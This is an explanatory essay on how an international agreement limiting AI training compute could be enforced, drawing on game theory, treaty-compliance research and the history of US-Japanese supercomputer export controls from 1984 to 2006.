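# Enforcing International Agreements on Advanced Computing

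## What an agreement on advanced computing would have to enforce

An international agreement on advanced computing would commit states to limit, license or report the use of very large amounts of computing power, especially the power firms use to build artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals range from a duty to announce large computations in advance to a ban on computations above a set size. Under any of them, some state or firm could gain by breaking the rule while others kept it. Enforcement includes any measure that would prevent such a breach, deter it or make it unprofitable, including the response once a breach is found. How hard enforcement would be depends partly on the equipment, which is new, and partly on states' incentives, which international relations scholars have studied for decades.

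### Chips, data centres and training runs

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that chips can do or have done. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. Engineers rate a chip in FLOP per second and measure a whole computation in total FLOP. An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of these operations at once, which suits AI because a model consists of billions of numbers that the chip repeatedly multiplies and adds. The best-known example, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in AI work. Any stock of AI chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

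Firms install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or makes it more capable. The chips process vast amounts of text, images or problems and adjust the model's numbers until its answers improve. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the finished model, called inference, also takes compute and can be done on the same chips. An inspector who walks through a data centre can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power it has, but learns very little about what the chips are being used for.

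The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for basing controls on compute. Advanced AI depends on it, and the compute used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Large clusters are hard to hide. Governments can withhold chips, unlike data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute is also measurable, and few companies can supply it.

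Those properties matter more because compute is so valuable. Armies want it for intelligence analysis, weapons modelling and the AI they are building into military systems. Governments expect AI to reshape industries from medicine to finance, and a firm without enough chips cannot train a competitive model. A more speculative belief is that the first country to build AI with general human-level ability will gain a decisive and lasting advantage over its rivals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this belief through American policy since 2022 and criticises it as dangerous and self-fulfilling. Whether or not the belief is true, a government that holds it will see far more at stake in a limit on compute than in a fishing quota.

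### The companies that make the chips

According to the research institute Epoch AI, an AI chip has three critical inputs: the logic die, which does the arithmetic; stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly; and advanced packaging, which joins the two.

Very few companies design or make these parts. Gizmodo reports that ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the three makers of the memory. Chen and Li describe how they are competing for the next round of orders in *Why TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck could lock AI memory makers into Nvidia's orbit*. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most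 of the finished products. Its competitors together hold 10 per cent of the market for AI graphics processors, according to Gizmodo, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would be better places to apply a limit than advanced logic production, because a restriction on either would fall almost entirely on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, most of which goes into phones, personal computers and other goods. Memory is also scarce. Epoch AI notes that all three suppliers have effectively sold out, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines.

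The Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and US governments have legal authority over firms that nobody can currently replace. This gives them a means of pressure, and it gives China, which has no such authority, a strong reason to build its own supply chain. The Cairo Review says the technology company Huawei is leading that effort. An agreement that relied on the present concentration of suppliers would need some other support to outlast it.

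### Rule, evidence, judgement, response

Enforcement has four parts, and an agreement can fail at any of them. The rule must be precise enough for a party to tell whether it is breaking it. Someone must be able to gather evidence of what the parties are doing, and someone must judge whether that evidence amounts to a breach. Finally, a breach must have consequences, because, as the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in 1961, detection deters only through the reaction it provokes.

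A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and foreign policy, outlines an agreement between the United States and China that includes all four. Neither country could carry out a training run above a stated amount of compute unless it declared the run and accepted monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would collect these records, compare them with inventories of chips and ask for access where they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. However, the hardest judgement, whether a discrepancy is a clerical error or a secret programme, would still be left to the two rival governments.

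The laboratories and cloud companies in that sketch would not be parties to the agreement. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, quote the standard definition from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds its parties. A company has no duties under it until a government creates them by statute, licence or regulation. This hardly matters for arms that governments own. But private firms own most AI chips, so a computing agreement needs two layers of enforcement, in which states hold each other to the treaty and each state holds its own firms to domestic law.

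A breach can begin in either layer. A firm may deceive its own government, or a government may quietly let a firm carry on, and the two can look identical from abroad. A developer can also bypass both layers by renting data-centre capacity in a country that has not joined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement that would use cloud companies as a check. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a very large run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. This works for rented chips, but not for a developer that owns its data centres or a state that runs its own.

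### When restraint pays

Game theorists describe the incentive to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states choose each year whether to observe a limit. If both do, each receives a payoff of 3. A state that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. In a single year, cheating is the better choice whatever the other state does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

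Repetition can rescue them. Let each state observe the limit until the other cheats, and then cheat for ever after, a strategy known as the grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Restraint for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and restraint is at least as good when

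3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A state has no reason to cheat if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. That threshold of one half is what the state gains by cheating, divided by what it loses when every state cheats instead of it alone.

The result assumes that the other side notices within a year. If a breach stays hidden for n years, the cheater gets 5 in each of those years and the condition becomes δ^n ≥ 0.5. With a lag of three years, δ must be at least 0.79. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives the same relation in continuous time. An agreement is easier to enforce when states care about the future, when they detect and answer violations quickly, when cheating gains them little in the short run and when the collapse of the deal would hurt them. The lag is the main worry for AI, because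 training compute would double six times in three years at the pace of the past decade.

A more serious difficulty is that punishment must take away the gain from cheating. In the standard game it does, because a cheater's payoff drops to 1 as soon as the other side responds. But suppose one successful breach yields a lasting lead, so that the cheater keeps receiving L every year even after the agreement has collapsed. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 2/(5 − L). If L is 2, a state must value the next year at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If L is 2.5, the required weight is 0.8. At L = 3 it reaches 1, which no state that discounts the future can meet. Above 3, restraint is never the better choice, and patience strengthens the incentive to cheat because a patient state puts more value on the later years of being ahead.

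Breaking the agreement can be worthwhile even if a permanent lead is uncertain. Suppose a breach has a probability p of securing 5 a year permanently and otherwise ends in the usual 1. The expected value of each later year is 1 + 4p, which reaches 3 when p is one-half. In this game, a government that thinks it has an even chance of a permanent lead has no reason to hold back. This is why the belief in a decisive advantage from AI damages the prospects of an agreement so much, and why the War on the Rocks article limits its scheme to a world in which neither side expects a small temporary lead to last. If that expectation is wrong, enforcement cannot rest mainly on punishment afterwards and has to detect preparations for a breach or keep the necessary chips away from the cheater.

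### The price of proof

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman are more hopeful about decisive breaches and more pessimistic about inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when a deal would save both sides the expense of an arms race. They find the usual answer, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its good faith could let the other side inspect.

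In their model one state might arm in secret, while another watches it and can answer with war or a build-up of its own. They also bargain over whatever they dispute, so the watching state can reward restraint with better terms. Secret arming costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ. Write S for the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the race, and G for the value of success over that of detection and punishment. The first state keeps the bargain if

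δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward a state stands to lose, weighted by the chance that monitoring or the new weapons themselves expose its breach. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Monitoring must be better if the state can arm faster or the prize is bigger.

If monitoring reveals only whether a state is arming, some deal is always possible, no matter how decisive a breach would be. With good enough monitoring, the watching state learns of a breach at once and responds just as it would have without a deal. Neither side is worse off militarily for having signed, and both have saved money in the meantime. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out this possibility because its payoffs are fixed, so neither player can raise the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation to keep a tempted partner from defecting. The argument assumes that a state can respond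 as quickly under the deal as without it. That may not hold for computing, because a state that has wound down its largest training runs would need time to restart them.

Monitoring, however, nearly always reveals more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. A workable deal therefore needs enough access to expose cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely grant. If exposing cheating takes more access than that, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through three periods. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. In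 the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each superpower could count from outside. Together these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases are, not how much of the spending this obstacle caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, and each arms race also had other causes.

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show how close two sides can come on inspections without agreeing. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, according to War on the Rocks. They also disagreed on procedures, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

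How hard it is to verify an agreement without exposing other secrets depends on what the agreement limits and what is located near it. Plants that make nuclear material are large, few and slow, whereas a workshop that turns the material into a bomb is small and could be on any military base. A ban on producing the material is therefore easier to verify without exposing other secrets than a ban on building bombs. Data centres fall between the two. They are large, use a lot of power and often belong to civilian companies, but the same cluster may serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next. According to the War on the Rocks article, a monitor might want records of chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself to establish that a run stayed under a limit. Those records would also show how fast a country can mobilise its compute and how a leading laboratory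 organises its most valuable work. Engineers hope to build hardware that confirms compliance without revealing anything else, but nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a hostile state's intelligence service.

### Bargaining before enforcement

States have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and Fearon's main point is that the conditions that help with enforcement can make it harder to agree. His model combines two games. In the first, two states hold out for different versions of a deal, each hoping the other will give in, and both are worse off without a deal while they wait. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the version they agreed on.

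Let the rival versions be worth x and y to the first state and 1 − x and 1 − y to the second, with x larger than y. Let c₁ and c₂ be the yearly costs of having no agreement and r the rate at which the states discount the future. If neither gives in immediately, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and costs of 0.5 each, the expected wait is 0.25/r years, where r is the annual discount rate. The states can expect to wait two and a half years at a discount rate of 10 per cent, five years at 5 per cent, and more than twelve at 2 per cent. The more they care about the future, the more they gain by holding out for good terms, because they will have to live with those terms for a long time. A treaty meant to govern AI permanently would therefore encourage states to hold out. A short treaty with a date for renegotiation might be quicker to conclude,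 but might also deter cheating less as it nears its end.

A lopsided deal between equally powerful states is harder to enforce than a balanced one, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to abandon it. A freeze on chip stocks at present levels would be lopsided against whichever country has fewer chips. States also have no incentive to negotiate seriously if they expect an agreement to be unenforceable, so existing treaties are a biased sample, made up largely of those whose enforcement problems looked solvable from the start.

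### Do states keep their promises?

That bias is at the centre of a long dispute about compliance. Chayes and Chayes, both lawyers, held that states have a general propensity to keep their agreements. They acknowledged that nobody can prove this statistically, or prove the opposite view that states break their word whenever it suits them, but they thought it the more useful working assumption. Their reasons are mostly about how governments function. Reassessing the merits of every commitment takes a lot of work, so officials follow the established rule, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to justify it at length. States also help to write the treaties they sign, so those treaties tend to suit their interests.

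On this view, most apparent violations happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to carry out its promise, or the required changes take time, rather than because the state is deliberately defying the treaty. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and may not work, so the remedy is clearer rules, help for weak administrations, more openness and ways of settling disputes. Some of this clearly applies to computing. States could argue over whether several smaller runs in different places count as one "training run", and many states that host data centres have no agency able to inspect them.

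Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this proves little. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the under-rehearsed orchestras play easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to join, and may comply because they chose ones that require little of them. The measure that matters is depth of cooperation, their term for the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it.

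In one model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the treaty cuts tariffs further. A cut of 5 per cent holds if each side can punish a violation for two periods. Even a threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. Early arms control agreements required little change. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building, and its successor left room for total warheads to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened the penalties as the rules became more demanding, and the World Trade Organization now authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects.

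The weak point in the argument of Downs and colleagues is a group of treaties from around the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with little provision for punishment. They suggest that these treaties were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have resisted them was collapsing. That may be right, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, since it lets them discount the clearest exceptions. For computing, their argument still seems stronger than that of Chayes and Chayes. A cap that stopped the leading firms from training the models they most want to train would be very deep, and good behaviour under undemanding treaties is poor evidence that states would respect it. A simple duty to report large runs would be much less demanding, and there the managerial advice of Chayes and Chayes may do much to secure compliance.

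Countries can also keep a treaty without achieving its purpose. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that members of the whaling convention fully respected its quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) therefore studied results instead of compliance in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. According to an account published by Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, sifted 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies. The team converted each outcome to a common scale and compared six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs, security, and trade and finance.

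Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers then compared four kinds of clause in treaties from the other five fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed signs of working better, but that complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency requirements made no measurable difference.

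This supports Downs and his colleagues more than their opponents, with some reservations. States choose whether to include penalties, and those that agree to them may have meant to comply anyway, so the penalties could be a sign of commitment rather than its cause. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out the American-Soviet arms agreements and any future agreement between Washington and Beijing alone. One result favours Chayes and Chayes. Effects were larger when studies measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which Poirier and Hoffman take as a hint that negotiation itself changes how governments behave. Still, a duty to declare training runs is a transparency requirement, and the record of other treaties suggests it would achieve little unless the parties also agree on what happens to a state that conceals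 a run.

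## Supercomputer export agreements, 1984 to 2006

Before the present debate about AI, governments had agreed on rules for advanced computing itself only once. In 1984 the United States and Japan, whose firms then made all the world's supercomputers, began to coordinate which countries could buy one and on what conditions. The agreement was between the two supplier countries, and the states they most wanted to hold back never signed it. Many other countries could get a supercomputer only by accepting conditions on who used it and for what.

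### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The arrangement built on the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep Western technology from strengthening the armies of the Soviet bloc. CoCom eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Their officials met in Paris, kept a common list of controlled goods and consulted one another often. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the power to block another member's export among CoCom's main features.

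That power was useful only when a firm asked for permission. Each firm's own government was responsible for catching unauthorised sales, and some governments were less diligent than others. In 1987 it emerged that the Japanese company Toshiba and Kongsberg, a defence contractor owned by the Norwegian state, had supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale made it harder for the US Navy to detect and track Soviet submarines, according to *The Return of Export Controls*. Members of Congress called for a ban on imports from both companies, and some also wanted to act against the Japanese government for failing to enforce its own law. The threat of losing American customers might deter other firms, but it came from one powerful member acting alone, and it could not undo this breach, since the Soviet navy kept its quieter propellers.

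### A secret arrangement with Japan

The American company Cray Research released the first supercomputers in the mid-1970s. Weapons designers used them to simulate nuclear explosions, and intelligence agencies and navies used them to break codes and track submarines. American export licences were enough to control supercomputers while only American firms made them. After Japanese firms entered the market in the early 1980s, the American and Japanese governments negotiated an agreement that Johnston calls the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan (*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, 1998). It went further than CoCom by covering sales to non-communist countries and limiting who could use a machine after delivery.

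Declassified papers in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) explain that refusing to sell supercomputers to Moscow would achieve little if Soviet scientists could run their programs on a Western machine in a third country. The United States and Japan therefore agreed to attach a "no access" clause to every foreign sale, which barred nationals of the countries CoCom targeted from using the machine. West Germany also took part. Washington treated even the existence of the arrangement as classified.

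The United States asked more of its customers than of itself. Excluding the Defense Department's machines, there were 109 American supercomputers worldwide. No general rule kept Soviet-bloc visitors off the 65 in the United States, and some had already used them for hundreds of hours. Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications to keep such visitors off its own machines. At a meeting in August 1985, most American agencies favoured banning them from government-owned computers, but the Energy Department and the White House science office asked for more time, and the agencies postponed a decision about universities. State Department staff had warned that without at least a ban covering government machines, it would be hard to keep Japan and West Germany in the partnership.

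For the first seven years, officials worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models and added any new machine that could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations per second. (Nvidia's H100 is about ten million times faster than that threshold, though at lower precision.) The Commerce Department settled the conditions of each sale informally with the few manufacturers (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995, *Building on the Basics*). Because neither the American nor the Japanese government published the terms, American firms could not tell whether licensing decisions were consistent or whether their Japanese competitors had to meet the same conditions.

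American manufacturers complained that Japan's controls were laxer than their own country's and that Japanese firms were selling in markets closed to them. The evidence is mixed. In 1985 the State Department described Japan as particularly vigorous, but in late 1986 the US government complained that Japan was not keeping to the ground rules for a sale to India. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an article opposed to looser controls, described Japan's controls as just as strict as America's. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in claiming that Japan was laxer. Still, they could have checked if the terms had been published, and their suspicion alone weakened their support for the controls.

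### The terms of June 1991

By 1990 the arrangement needed revising because relations with Moscow were improving, several European firms not bound by it seemed ready to build supercomputers, and its list of named machines could not keep up with the market. American and Japanese officials renegotiated it between March and June 1991, and this time they announced the result.

They replaced the list with a performance threshold, defining a supercomputer as any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CoCom had adopted the MTOPS measure the year before. Officials calculated the rating from a machine's specifications, chiefly how fast its processors executed instructions and the length of the numbers they handled. The rating was easy to check because nobody had to run a program, but it gave little indication of how well a computer would perform on a particular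 problem.

The White House (1991) announced that the two governments would consult each other before every export to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would also require strict safeguards against misuse for these exports. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The announcement did not mention a veto.

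The safeguards came in five levels, depending on the buyer's country. Sales between the United States and Japan were free of controls, and major allies such as Britain and France faced minimal ones. Buyers in South Korea, Sweden and similar countries had to provide a safeguards plan. Others also needed a certificate from their own government. Buyers in the most restricted destinations, such as Iran, faced all of these requirements, and officials still generally refused the sales. According to Goodman and colleagues, a plan could include round-the-clock surveillance of the computer, software that recorded its activity for later review, and limits on which staff could enter.

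### The Cray in New Delhi

India was the hardest customer for such a system to handle. It was neither an ally nor a communist state. It bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also had a convincing civilian reason to want a supercomputer, which was to forecast the monsoon its farmers depend on. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Slower machines took more than 150 hours, by which time over half of the ten days had passed.

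Negotiators were deadlocked over safeguards for about a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and the right to inspect it without warning. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped them. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, so the United States and Japan had agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale. Without such rules, India could have weakened each seller's conditions by threatening to buy from the other.

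The governments next disagreed over the model. India asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24, but Washington considered it too powerful and would release only the one-processor XMP-14. They signed an agreement in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and noted that the only previous buyers of the XMP-14 abroad were Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a minister defended the purchase in that chamber, the upper house of India's parliament. He said that the two models had identical processors and contained the same technology, and that the XMP-14 was enough for India's needs. The United States had thus limited the capacity India received without withholding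 the technology. The two governments also promised to consult regularly so that later sales would keep up with technical progress and India's growing ability.

The machine went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Despite the concessions of 1986, the United States barred its use for nuclear and space research and kept it under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram in *Fray over Cray*. The restrictions seem to have worked. In 1992 Indian newspapers complained that engineers had failed to get time on the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and Cray officials cited these reports as proof that the safeguards were sound. The restrictions also kept most of India's civilian scientists from using the machine.

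A second sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but officials in Washington argued for two years over how to keep it from being diverted to weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that the computer was on the floor of a Wisconsin factory, where Cray was using its internal components to test spare parts. No one else wanted the machine, whose design was by then 11 years old.

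India had also spent $10 million on developing a computer of its own. Within three years its engineers produced the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available processors. On paper, the newest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. The Param cost about $350,000, and by early 1993 it had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group also built machines, for strategic work that the Americans had barred India from doing on the Cray.

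People on both sides in Washington claimed that events had proved them right. An official at Cray said that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, answered that the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. Others argued that the delay had held back India's secret weapons programme, but nobody has published evidence of how long any such delay lasted, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The homemade machines were an imperfect substitute. Users had to rewrite their programs for them, and the nuclear research centre was later planning to buy a Cray for its most demanding jobs. However, Milhollin's argument does not account for the control that the United States gave up by refusing the sale. The Cray in New Delhi came with guards and a list of forbidden uses, whereas India could use a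 Param however it liked and sell it to anyone.

### CoCom's end and a rising limit

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to target, and they dissolved it in March 1994. Its successor, the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia and other former targets. Members report certain sales twice a year and refusals within 60 days, but each decides for itself what to license. No member can veto another's sale, and a member can sell a buyer an item that another member has just refused to sell it, a practice called "undercutting". The main multilateral check on computer exports thus became an exchange of information, although the agreement with Japan survived for a time.

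Meanwhile, American industry was pressing for higher limits. By 1993 engineers' ordinary desktop workstations were exceeding the 195 MTOPS limit, which made their manufacturers subject to rules written for supercomputers. Sun Microsystems complained of losing customers to Taiwanese and Korean firms outside CoCom. The industry had lobbied hard during the 1992 presidential campaign, and Californian technology companies had strongly supported Bill Clinton. In September 1993 his new administration proposed raising the limit to 2,000 MTOPS.

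Japan would accept only 1,500. Johnston attributes the lower figure to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a Japanese protest at a unilateral American decision, and Goodman and colleagues also say the compromise was reached in talks with Japan. Two years later, the United States wanted a much higher figure. American firms, which had once accused Japan of laxity, now said it was stalling to protect its own manufacturers from stronger American competitors. State Department officials suggested ending the accord unless Japan gave way. *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995) reported that by December 1995 the two sides had reached an accommodation that let the American changes proceed. Officials would not say whether Japan had adopted the same policy.

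The new American rules sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies needed no licence, and exports to a middle group, including South America, needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. Iran, Iraq and other hostile states could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and its limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian, which the exporter now judged. The table shows how the limit for third-tier countries changed.

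| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 (US-Japan definition of a supercomputer) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (revised definition) |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999, announced | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months, but this only kept pace with the computers on sale in shops. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

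### Why machine speed stopped working as a limit

Goodman and colleagues explained to the US government in 1995 where such a limit has to fall. It must be higher than the speed of the fastest computer that nobody can realistically control, because a determined buyer will get anything slower anyway, and lower than the speed needed for the military work it is supposed to prevent. In mid-1995 they put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of important military uses began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, so a useful limit was still possible. But they expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 by 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

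Whether a computer's export could be controlled depended partly on how its maker sold it. Cray sold its machines directly, in small numbers, and its engineers had to install and maintain them. Workstation companies relied on dealers and resellers, so often no single firm knew where a given machine had ended up. These uncontrollable machines kept getting faster, while the computing power needed to design a particular weapon did not increase and could even fall as software improved. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. Each time the government raised the export limit to match the market, it allowed the sale of computers powerful enough for another set of military uses. The same difficulty affects compute thresholds for training AI.

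Parallel processing made export limits harder to enforce. A traditional supercomputer gained its speed from a few exceptionally fast processors, while a parallel computer divides a problem among many ordinary processors that work at the same time and exchange results. Early parallel computers held several processors in one cabinet, with room for more, so a customer could buy a machine below the limit and upgrade it later. Chinese buyers reportedly did this, starting with computers of about 1,900 MTOPS and adding boards that took them well past 2,000. Engineers then learned to join whole computers into clusters, using standard network equipment and freely available software. According to *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, they had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on open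 sale when the limit for a single machine was 28,000.

Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. Clusters with slow connections also run badly on problems whose parts depend heavily on one another. But the expertise was available worldwide, including in China and India, and licensing each machine could not stop anyone from combining machines that needed no licence. An AI data centre is a huge cluster, so a limit on the speed of a single chip could be evaded in the same way.

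GAO also showed that the limit had drifted far from its purpose. The administration had set the August 2000 figure just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine that manufacturers expected to sell widely within months. The administration's report to Congress discussed 22 military uses of computers below the new limit, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172. The report did not assess how any of these uses would affect American security. The 2002 figure matched the performance of a popular 32-processor server.

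By then almost nobody defended MTOPS as a measure. Tests had shown that the real performance of delivered systems could differ from their rating by a factor of two. An advisory committee found that none of three possible replacements would solve the problem of clusters. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new formula, which counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The United States switched to it in 2006. The new formula measured a single computer's speed better than MTOPS had, but it still didn't solve the problem of clusters.

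### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM asked for licences to sell supercomputers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, and the US government refused both. Early in 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had American supercomputers anyway.

Several of the computers came from Silicon Graphics, which had just bought Cray. They were rated at about 4,500 MTOPS each, more than twice the limit for a military buyer, and were meant for Chelyabinsk-70, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had relied on what the customer told it and had believed it needed no licence. Its chief executive said that the Russians had spoken of environmental science and that the firm had been naive. Yet the Commerce Department's 1995 directory for exporters and the institute's website both listed it as a nuclear weapons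 design facility. The new rules made the exporter responsible for checking the buyer, even though it could lose the sale by doing so.

The IBM case looks less like naivety. The company's Moscow subsidiary sold 17 computers that ended up at Arzamas-16, another nuclear weapons laboratory, and the State Department believed it had already refused a licence for these machines. Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post that the subsidiary told IBM's headquarters the computers were for oil exploration, and that a Russian who worked for IBM later installed at least 16 of them at the laboratory. The subsidiary admitted having had reason to believe the work was nuclear.

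IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty in July 1998. The court fined it $8.5 million, and the Commerce Department added a $171,000 civil penalty and a two-year export ban, which the department immediately suspended, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). Both payments were the largest the law allowed, but IBM's annual revenue was about $80 billion. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty only in 2003, seven years after its sale, and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, to which the Bureau of Industry and Security added $182,000 for this and other violations. The suspended ban was probably the more serious threat, since a technology company that cannot export loses much of its market, but the government was not willing to enforce it.

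American courts had no power over the buyer. Russia declined to return the IBM machines, and after two years of negotiation it agreed only to move 16 of them to a civilian computing centre in the same closed city, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. The machines were nearly three years old by then, and Sun put the average life of one of its own products at 18 months. Before the end of 1997, the United States did recover a Sun computer that a Hong Kong distributor had sold without a licence to a Chinese military research institute.

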